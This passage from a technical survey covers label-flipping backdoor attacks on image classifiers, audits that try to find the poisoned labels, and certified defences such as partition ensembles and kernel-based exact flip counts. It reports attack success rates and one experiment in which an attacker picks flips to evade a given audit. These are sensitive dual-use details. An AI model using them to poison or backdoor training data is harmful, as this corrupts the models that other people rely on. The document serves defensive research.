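The attack depended more on knowledge of the images than of the network. When the attacker could see 80% of the training set, 1,500 flips achieved 98.5% success. The success rate fell to 74.1% with 40% of the images and to 21.8% with 20%. A group of crowd workers who saw only 20% of the images would therefore have had limited success with this method.

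Jha and colleagues also tested the attack on a victim who froze the features of a large vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layer. The attacker had prepared the labels with ResNet-32. With 1,500 flips, the attack succeeded 40.2% of the time and clean accuracy was 94.27%. An attacker who optimised the flips for the Transformer's features might do better.

### Soft labels from a teacher

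Knowledge distillation, which trains a student network on a teacher's outputs, had a reputation as a defence against backdoors. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher with an ordinary backdoor that worked on 99.9% of triggered images. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for clean images responded to the trigger only 0.2% of the time, because those outputs did not reveal the backdoor.

Their second attack, softFLIP, skips the rounding in step 3 and gives the student soft labels directly. The attacker mixes each one with the truth:

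*label = α × true label + (1 − α) × soft label from step 2*

A larger α makes the labels more accurate and the backdoor weaker. For ResNet-18, α = 0.6 gave 93.25% clean accuracy and 95.6% attack success, while α = 0.9 gave 93.91% and 33.6%. At α = 0.6, the attack succeeded more often and reduced clean accuracy less than 1,000 hard flips did on the same network. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because softFLIP can alter every label slightly and so has no flip count.

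When α is above 0.5, the true class always has the largest share of the label, so someone who compared each picture with its top label would find nothing wrong. An owner who kept only the top label would also recover the correct labels exactly, but would lose the extra detail that makes distillation useful.

In these experiments, the student trained on labels that the attacker had computed separately. An attacker who wanted to share a working teacher model would also have to make it produce those labels for the student's images.

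### Choosing a trigger that is easy to learn

FLIP starts with a trigger and searches for label flips that will plant it, while two later methods start from features that some training images already have. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies this idea to ordinary image classification, but Xu, Yang and colleagues report in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) that its attack succeeds less than half the time on CIFAR-10.

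Xu and colleagues train a generative network to find a natural feature, such as a background colour, that is easy to detect and has little to do with an image's class. The attacker relabels the training images in which the feature is strongest. At test time, the generator adds the feature to any image the attacker wants misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the attack flipped at most 0.5% of the labels in each source class, succeeded 97.9% of the time, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

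Label-only backdoors usually reduce clean accuracy. If the relabelled training images share a natural feature, a similar proportion of ordinary test images will have it too, and the network will misclassify them. The FLIP results roughly fit this explanation, since flipping 2% of the labels lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and flipping 3% lowered it by 2.5.

The two groups disagree about how well FLIP works, and neither group's figures describe its performance on deep networks in general. Xu and colleagues found it highly sensitive to the victim's architecture and unsuccessful on MNIST. Averaged over six datasets, it often had to lower clean accuracy by more than eight points to exceed 50% success. But they attacked images from every class instead of only trucks, and their default victim was another variant of ResNet-18. Jha and colleagues had already found that attacking all classes takes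 more flips, with 1,000 flips achieving 88.9% success instead of 99.4%.

Training methods designed for noisy labels did not stop the newer attack. DivideMix, which had failed against BadLabel, left the attack's success rate at 100% on CIFAR-10. A standard tool for finding label errors also failed, because it flags labels to which the network assigns low confidence, and the network had learned the attacker's labels with high confidence.

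### Looking for the flips inside the poisoned network

An owner who suspects poisoned labels can audit them, delete the suspicious images and retrain. The best-known audits train a network on the suspect labels and then examine its features. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) is based on the observation that a poisoned class contains a large group of correctly labelled images and a small group of mislabelled ones. If the groups are far enough apart, the direction in which the features vary most will separate them.

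*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) made this more sensitive. It estimates the centre and spread of each class in a way that a few outliers can't distort much, then rescales the features so that the clean images vary about equally in every direction. This makes the mislabelled group stand out.

Jha and colleagues tested three such audits against FLIP with 1,000 flipped labels and the wave trigger. Clustering and spectral signatures barely reduced attack success, from 99.4% on the undefended network to 96.3% and 98.4%. SPECTRE reduced it to 1.3% and raised clean accuracy from 90.68% to 92.06%. The undefended result therefore did not show how well a defended network could do. The flips were not designed to evade SPECTRE, so the 1.3% is not a reliable guide to its performance against an adaptive attack.

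Dey and Islam suspected that audits of this kind examine the wrong features. A network that fits a flipped label learns to treat the image as a member of its new class, which hides the error. They tested this by running the same audit on different features. For each image, the audit finds the 20 nearest neighbours and counts how many have a different label, much like the relabelling defence that Paudice and colleagues proposed for linear classifiers in 2018.

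They measured detection with AUROC, which is the probability that the audit ranks a randomly chosen flipped image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. In an attack that used 1,500 flips to make triggered dogs look like cats, the results were:

| Features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.967 |
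| ResNet-32 trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

DINOv2 is a public image network trained without labels, so the attacker's label flips can't affect it. The last row shows that features learned from labels expose errors very well unless the network was trained on those errors. It isn't a usable defence, because an owner who already has clean labels doesn't need an audit.

The advantage of frozen features has limits. DINOv2 already separates CIFAR-10 classes well, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using its features is 96.3% accurate. It may do worse on medical scans or satellite pictures, which Dey and Islam did not test. Audits that ignore the labels and only look for an odd cluster within a class can also do worse on frozen features. When DINOv2's features replaced the poisoned network's, the clustering method's AUROC on images labelled "cat" fell from 0.903 to 0.122, because the poisoned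 network had created the cluster and DINOv2's features did not contain it.

### What the audits delete, and what remains after retraining

Dey and Islam compared SPECTRE with their own prototype audit, which uses DINOv2 features. The prototype audit averages the features of each class, drops the 20% of images furthest from that average and computes the average again. It treats an image as suspicious if the image is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. For each audit, they deleted the images it selected, trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest and averaged the results over three runs.

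| Attack | Audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

On truck to deer, both audits nearly eliminate the backdoor, but SPECTRE deletes a fifth of the training set. Only 1,500 labels were wrong, so at least 8,500 of the deleted images were correctly labelled. On dog to cat, SPECTRE deletes as many images, and the attack still works about half the time. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also judge defences by both attack success and the amount of data discarded.

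Much of that inefficiency comes from not knowing which class to search. Dey and Islam set SPECTRE to delete 20% of every class, because a real owner would not know the attacker's target. When they supplied the target class, SPECTRE was roughly as efficient as the prototype audit at finding the dog-to-cat flips. SPECTRE also requires an extra training run to produce the features, which makes the process take about twice as long as training once. The prototype audit adds about 8% to training time.

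The difference between the two attacks probably reflects how similar the classes are. Dey and Islam used DINOv2 features to count the images whose flipped label would match the clean labels of at least half their neighbours. They found 265 such dogs for the label "cat" and no such trucks for the label "deer". They also tested flips from car to truck and from cat to dog, where the counts were 72 and 82. After the prototype audit, the attack success rate was about 24% on each of the three pairs with a count above zero, and 0.2% on truck to deer. A count of zero is promising for the defender, but they trained networks on only one of the 29 CIFAR-10 pairs that have it.

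### Success that needs no attack

Even without flipped labels, a network classifies some triggered dogs as cats because the two look alike. When Dey and Islam trained on clean labels, 6.1% of triggered dogs were classified as cats, compared with 0.1% of triggered trucks classified as deer. No defence can be expected to reduce the dog-to-cat rate below 6.1% without also making the network better at telling dogs from cats.

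Subtracting the 6.1% floor makes the prototype audit look slightly more effective on dog to cat. The attack raised the rate to 94.67%, 88.6 points above the floor, and the audit reduced it to 24.30%, 18.2 points above. About a fifth of the attack's effect remained, rather than the quarter suggested by dividing 24.30% by 94.67%. If 10% of triggered dogs were classified as cats, ordinary error would account for more than half of that rate, but the same rate for trucks and deer would be clear evidence of a backdoor.

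The natural-feature attack needs the same check. Its generator alters the whole image, and some altered images might fool a clean network as well.

### One corner instead of four

Attacks must also use the same trigger for their success rates to be comparable. For 1,500 flips with the patch trigger, Jha and colleagues reported 99.9% success and 89.91% clean accuracy. Dey and Islam reported almost the same clean accuracy, 89.94%, but only 32.4% success.

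Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner, while the published attack put it in all four. Jha and colleagues chose four so that the patch would survive random cropping, a normal part of training. One patch also changes only a quarter as many pixels. Both figures could be correct, and Dey and Islam drew no conclusions about defences from this trigger. But a reader who saw only the 32.4%, described as the result of a patch attack on ResNet-32, could easily have thought the network fairly resistant.

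### Why a good detection score can leave a working backdoor

Researchers often compare audits only by AUROC. Dey and Islam also deleted the same number of images after each audit and retrained the network. The table gives their dog-to-cat results for three audits on DINOv2 features, with 2,728 images deleted each time. Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors.

| Audit | AUROC | Clean accuracy after retraining | Attack success after retraining |
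|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 90.57% | 67.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 92.04% | 25.7% |

The audit with the lowest AUROC produced the safest network. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the owner deletes only those at the top. An audit could rank 2,728 clean images above every flipped one and still score 0.944, because each flipped image would rank above the other 45,772 clean ones. Deleting the top 2,728 would remove no flipped images.

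Measures that focus on the top of the ranking are more useful but still incomplete. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends heavily on how many of the top-ranked images are flipped, was 0.727 for the prototype audit. The neighbour test (0.348) and Confident Learning (0.353) scored almost the same, yet Confident Learning left a noticeably stronger backdoor.

Some of the other reversals that Dey and Islam report are too small to mean much. For example, two versions of the prototype audit left attack success rates of 23.0% and 25.7%, which differ by about as much as results vary between training runs. The gap between Confident Learning and the prototype audit is far larger than that variation.

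A backdoor can also survive an audit that finds most of the flips. At this budget, the neighbour test caught 67.7% of the 1,500 flips, leaving about 485 in the training set. In the truck-to-deer experiments, the attack succeeded 87.2% of the time with 500 well-chosen flips and 12.4% of the time with 150. An audit may therefore have to catch about 90% of the 1,500 flips before the attack largely fails, although the exact share depends on which flips remain.

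In all of these evaluations, the attacker knew nothing about the audit. When Dey and Islam let the attacker avoid flips that a particular audit would flag, the ranking reversed: the prototype audit missed nearly all the flips chosen to evade it, while the cruder neighbour test caught more than half of them. Avoiding detection also weakened the backdoor, because the attacker had to give up many of the most effective flips. This attacker could choose which images to relabel but not their new labels, so a stronger adaptive attack may well exist.

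## Certificates for ensembles and exact flip counts for wide networks, 2021 to 2026

Randomised smoothing over labels was practical only for a linear final layer, because sampling votes from deep networks would have required training thousands of them on noisy labels. Levine and Feizi's method works without adding noise. It divides the labels among many models, so that each flip can affect only one model, and has the models vote. They released the work in 2020 and presented it at a conference in 2021.

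### One flip, one vote

Their method for label flips is Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation (SS-DPA). It has four steps:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and deal them out in turn into k parts.
2. Train a feature extractor on all the images without using any labels.
3. Train one classifier for each part, using the shared features and only that part's labels.
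4. Give a test image the class that most of the classifiers choose. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

Flipping labels can't change the first two steps, so each flip affects only the classifier whose part contains that label. Training must also be deterministic, since an unaffected classifier could otherwise change its vote by chance when the owner retrains it. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the order of the examples and the random seeds.

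Suppose 25 classifiers vote on a picture of a truck, with 14 votes for "truck", 7 for "deer" and 4 for other classes. At worst, each flip moves one vote from "truck" to "deer", which narrows the gap by two votes.

| Flips | Votes for truck | Votes for deer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 |

The prediction survives any three flips. In general, if the winning class has n₁ votes and its closest rival n₂, the certificate is:

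*r = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down*

Ties go to the class with the lower number, so if that is the rival, the owner first adds one to n₂. Even when the vote is unanimous, the certificate can't cover more than k/2 flips.

### Many weak classifiers

The table gives results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 German traffic-sign pictures in 43 classes. The median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%.

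| Image set | Parts (k) | Labels per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips | Most possible (k/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 500 |
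| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 | 200 |

On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA's 392 flips is more than twice the median of 175 that Rosenfeld and colleagues certified, and both methods use SimCLR features there. The gain is larger on MNIST, partly because SS-DPA uses better features from RotNet, a network that learns from unlabelled images by predicting how far each one has been rotated.

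Good features matter so much because each classifier sees so few labels. Levine and Feizi also tested a version that lets an attacker add or remove whole images, so each network must learn everything from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 parts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 44.52% before any attack. The best median certificate was 9 added or removed images, with 50 parts. Much of SS-DPA's strength therefore depends on the owner being able to trust the images.

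For MNIST 1/7, Levine and Feizi took the idea to its extreme and gave each classifier a single label. They first split the images into two clusters without using labels, so they needed the labels only to identify which cluster contained the ones and which contained the sevens. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction was certifiably safe from 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. By comparison, the undefended network of 2020 kept at most 0.65% accuracy with 2,000 flips.

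The figure of 5,952 is also exact. It implies that 12,456 of the 13,007 training labels agree with the correct cluster names and 551 disagree. Flipping 5,953 of the labels that agree would reverse the majority and the prediction for every test image. The method works so well because ones and sevens form two clean clusters, which few image classes do.

### Overlapping parts and a second vote

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the parts overlap. They split the training set into smaller pieces and combine copies of these pieces into larger training sets. Each label then reaches a fixed set of several classifiers. Some of these may already vote against the winning class, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting those. Run-Off Election (Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a second round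 of voting in which every classifier chooses between the two leading classes.

Such methods may have limited room to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify a test image correctly, then a learner trained on N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition ensembles and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided their classifiers need as few clean examples as possible. Even then, the best possible defence might tolerate 600 flips where these methods tolerate 200.

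All of these certificates allow the attacker to choose new flips for each test image. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) derives a version for partition ensembles in which the attacker has a single budget for a whole group of test points. This restriction can't lower the certified accuracy.

### Where the vote count is too pessimistic

Half the vote gap is the number of flips an attacker needs only if a single flip can change the vote of any classifier the attacker picks. That is plausible when each classifier is trained on 20 labels, but much less plausible when each is trained on 1,000, as with 50 parts on CIFAR-10. The median of 25 reported there is the highest number the formula allows.

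Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with a calculation they call EnsembleCert. For each classifier, they find how many label flips it takes to change its vote to each other class. They then look for the combination of vote changes that overturns the ensemble's result with the fewest flips.

Suppose five classifiers vote on a two-class problem, four for "dog" and one for "fish". The gap is three, so the vote count certifies the prediction against one label flip. Suppose also that changing the four "dog" votes would take 4, 6, 9 and 11 flips respectively. The attacker has to change two of them, which takes at least 4 + 6 = 10 flips, so the prediction survives any 9 flips.

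With more than two classes, the attacker may do better by moving some votes to a third class. Each such move closes the gap by one vote instead of two, but it may take fewer flips. Choosing one option for each classifier so that the total number of flips is lowest is a version of the knapsack problem. It can be solved exactly because the number of classifiers is small and the solving time grows with the square of that number.

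It is hard to find how many label flips are needed to change each classifier. For a deep network, this is the two-level problem that has held up the field since 2011. Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve it for networks so wide that training them amounts to using a much simpler method.

### The neural tangent kernel

Consider a network with output f(x) for an image x, and write ∇f(x) for the list of slopes of that output with respect to each weight. A training step on x moves the weights along ∇f(x), up or down depending on the label. This changes the output for another image x′ in proportion to ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the average of this product over random starting weights:

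*Q(x, x′) = average of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)*

It measures how much training on one image affects the output for another.

In an ordinary network, the slopes change with the weights, so the kernel changes during training. A very wide network has so many weights that each one changes only slightly, and the kernel stays almost constant. At infinite width, the kernel is constant, and training the network with the hinge loss and a penalty on the final layer's weights gives the same predictions as a support vector machine with kernel Q. Training it with a penalised squared error instead gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which is penalised least squares with a kernel.

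This restores the convexity that made attacks on support vector machines tractable. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, used it to certify networks against an attacker who alters the inputs. Their certificates were not exact, because altering an input also changes the kernel, and they could only bound that change. Label flips do not change the kernel, because Q depends on the images and the network's design but not on the labels.

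### LabelCert: exact but slow

Sabanayagam and colleagues turned this into the first exact certificate for neural networks against label flips, called LabelCert. With labels written as +1 and −1, the equivalent support vector machine gives a test image t the score:

*f(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ Q(t, xᵢ)*

Training chooses a weight αᵢ between 0 and C for each example. The attacker chooses the labels, and the weights then change in response.

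Because training is convex, a set of weights is optimal if and only if it satisfies certain known conditions. Sabanayagam and colleagues add these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints, which removes the need to solve a separate training problem. They then rewrite every product of variables exactly as a set of linear constraints. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it. If the lowest score the attacker can reach still has the right sign, no set of flips within the budget changes the prediction.

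The same approach can certify the whole test set against one list of label flips. The software then searches for the flips that change the most predictions, which gives the exact worst case for an indiscriminate attack.

This revealed a plateau that weaker methods could have missed. For one network on the 20-label citation graph mentioned earlier, going from one flip to two reduced the share of safe predictions by 25.6 percentage points, while going from four to five reduced it by only 0.8 points. Similar plateaus appeared on other graphs, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain them.

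The connections between nodes in these graphs appear to make predictions more robust to label flips. With one label flipped, a common graph network kept 86.4% of its predictions, while a plain network that ignored the connections kept 66.0%. LabelCert needs three binary variables for every training label, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, it is practical only up to a few hundred training points.

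### ScaLabelCert: exact by sorting

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by choosing C so small that the labels no longer affect the weights. Training a support vector machine means minimising:

*−Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ), with each αᵢ between 0 and C*

The slope of this quantity with respect to αᵢ is:

*−1 + Σⱼ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

Each α is at most C and every label is +1 or −1, so the sum is at most C times the sum of the absolute kernel values in row i. If C is small enough that this bound is at most 1 for every row, the slope is never positive. Raising any αᵢ then never makes the objective worse, so every αᵢ ends up at its limit C, whatever the labels are.

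With equal weights, the sign of the score depends only on Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, xᵢ), a fixed weighted sum of the labels like the one in the earlier toy classifier. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than half the total. Flipping the largest contributions first is again optimal, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum. For 50,000 labels, finding the attack takes little more than sorting a list.

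With ten classes, the model computes one score per class, and the attacker compares the predicted class with each other class in turn. If the model predicts "truck" and the attacker is considering "deer", relabelling a truck as a deer narrows the gap between their scores twice as much as relabelling a cat as a deer, because it lowers the "truck" score as well as raising the "deer" score. Sorting the flips by how much they narrow the gap again gives the exact minimum number for a single model. For the classifiers in an ensemble, Mohgaonkar and colleagues need the minimum number of flips to reach each particular class. They can only bound this number, but the upper and lower bounds nearly coincide in their experiments.

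For kernel regression, sorting gives the exact flip count for any penalty λ fixed in advance, without requiring a small C. This works because the regression weights solve a linear system that contains the images and λ but no labels. The system has one row and one column per training image, so CIFAR-10 requires a matrix of 2.5 billion entries. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore used regression without partitioning only on MNIST 1/7.

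### When the two bounds meet

The sorted attack gives a number of flips that is enough, and the proof that the attack is optimal rules out any smaller number. A single calculation therefore gives equal upper and lower bounds on robustness.

This works for an undefended model because the calculation uses neither added noise nor a vote. For a wide network that meets the conditions above, it removes the uncertainty that the rough attacks of 2020 left about undefended networks. But like any undefended baseline, the exact count does not limit what a different training method could achieve.

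### Fewer parts, or none

Mohgaonkar and colleagues put very wide networks on top of the features that Levine and Feizi had trained. The table gives medians for kernel regression with a large penalty, taken over only the images that the model classifies correctly when trained on clean labels.

| Image set | Penalty λ | Few parts | Median certified flips | Many parts | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
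| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

With 10 parts, the old formula could certify at most 5 flips, so nearly all of the 219 comes from analyzing the classifiers' internals.

SS-DPA had already exceeded 219, reaching medians of 392 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200, even though those medians covered the whole test set, including the images it misclassified. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report a 26.5% improvement over the older approach, but this compares 219 with the 173 that the same heavily penalised classifiers achieve with 1,000 parts. The comparison still shows that an owner can get a respectable guarantee from 10 models instead of 1,000.

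The trend also depends on the penalty. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts, and the trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest that a weakly penalised classifier is unstable, so a few flips can change its vote however much data it has. In that case, the attacker will need more flips only if there are more classifiers. For support vector machines with a small C, the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the median dropped sharply at first and then levelled off.

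A single model often did better than an ensemble of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, one support vector machine trained on all 50,000 labels kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. SS-DPA can certify nothing beyond 500 flips, but that limit comes from its formula with 1,000 parts, so we can infer little from it about how robust the ensemble is. The results on MNIST 1/7 are better evidence. There, a single regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% when the best ensemble of such models, with 10 parts, had fallen to zero.

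Splitting the data can help an attacker. If 900 labels all support the correct answer with equal weight, overturning a single model takes 451 flips. If the labels are instead split into nine parts of 100 and the majority of parts decides the answer, the attacker needs to win only five parts, with 51 flips in each, for a total of 255.

The calculation assumes that a single model uses all its labels evenly, which strong regularisation encourages. The predictions of a large network that memorises individual labels might be far easier to overturn, in which case splitting its data could be worthwhile.

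### How far the counts apply to ordinary networks

The equivalence with a kernel method is exact only for infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference in output is, with high probability, at most some constant times:

*ln w / √w*

This is 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million, so making a network a thousand times wider reduces the bound by a factor of 16. The constant is also unknown in practice. An exact count depends on the flip at which the score crosses zero. Scores near that point are small, so a modest difference in output could change the count in either direction.

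A more basic problem is that the kernel of an infinitely wide network doesn't change during training, so flipped labels can't alter the network's features. In end-to-end training at normal widths they can, and this effect, which the theory leaves out, is what makes ordinary deep networks hard to analyse.

Strong regularisation further narrows the scope of the results. When every αᵢ is at its limit, each training image counts according to its similarity to the test image, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that such a model is a kind of weighted nearest-neighbour classifier. It is not adjusted to fit the examples it misclassifies. Standard image networks can fit completely random labels, so they respond quite differently to a flip. Strong regularisation seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, since models with a small C remained competitive on CIFAR-10 features with those trained at larger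 values.

The network used for CIFAR-10 was also very simple, with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it could compute only a linear function of its inputs, however wide it was. The exact counts for CIFAR-10 therefore describe a linear classifier on frozen SimCLR features, much like the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues smoothed in 2020. They are useful to an owner who trains a final layer on features learned without labels, but they provide very little evidence about a ResNet trained from scratch on the poisoned labels.

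### Bounds for networks of ordinary width

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify the network that the owner actually trains. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every weight, and at each training step they widen these limits to cover the smallest and largest updates that any allowed poisoning could cause. If a test image gets the same class for every set of weights within the final limits, no attack within the budget can change its prediction. This typically takes less than twice as long as normal training.

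The limits are safe but often far too wide. Suppose one flip can move the first weight by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, while a different flip does the reverse. An attacker who can flip only one label can't move both weights by 0.4, but the limits allow for it. These errors add up over thousands of weights and many steps. To get useful guarantees, the owner often has to train with larger batches or for fewer passes than usual, and the results are weaker with more than two classes.

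Sosnin and colleagues compared certified accuracy under label flips on MNIST, with the images reduced to 32 features. Their method beat randomised smoothing only for small numbers of flips and never beat the partition ensemble, though the ensemble needed 3,000 models. Their attack budget applies to each batch rather than the whole dataset, so the attacker they consider can be considerably stronger.

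The method did better when most of the network was fixed. In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, with the rarest disease left out. Its dense layer was then fine-tuned on new scans that included that disease. An attacker would have had to mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the level of the original network. This is a realistic use, but it again relies on lower layers that the attacker could not affect.

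Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared these bounds with their own exact counts on CIFAR-10, training a linear layer on SimCLR features for two passes. The exact method certified many more predictions. Some of the gap could come from small differences between the two models, but most of it probably comes from the looseness of the bounds. Inside an ensemble, the bounds still certified more than the vote gap alone.

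*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tightens the limits with mixed-integer programming and suggests combining them with ensembles. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) then removes the approximation entirely by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. For a network of any width, the solution is both the worst possible attack and a proof that no worse one exists.

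So far, the problem has been solved only for small linear models. The resulting certificate also holds for only one set of starting weights and one order of the training data, while the kernel methods average over random starts. A model owner who fixes both in advance could rely on it, but someone comparing network designs would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds.

There is still no certificate close to the true number of flips for a deep image network trained end to end. The kernel methods could at least provide a better attack. Researchers could flip the labels that ScaLabelCert ranks highest, train an ordinary network on the altered data and check whether the prediction changes. Each changed prediction would give a valid upper bound on that network's robustness, even though the ranking came from an infinitely wide network.
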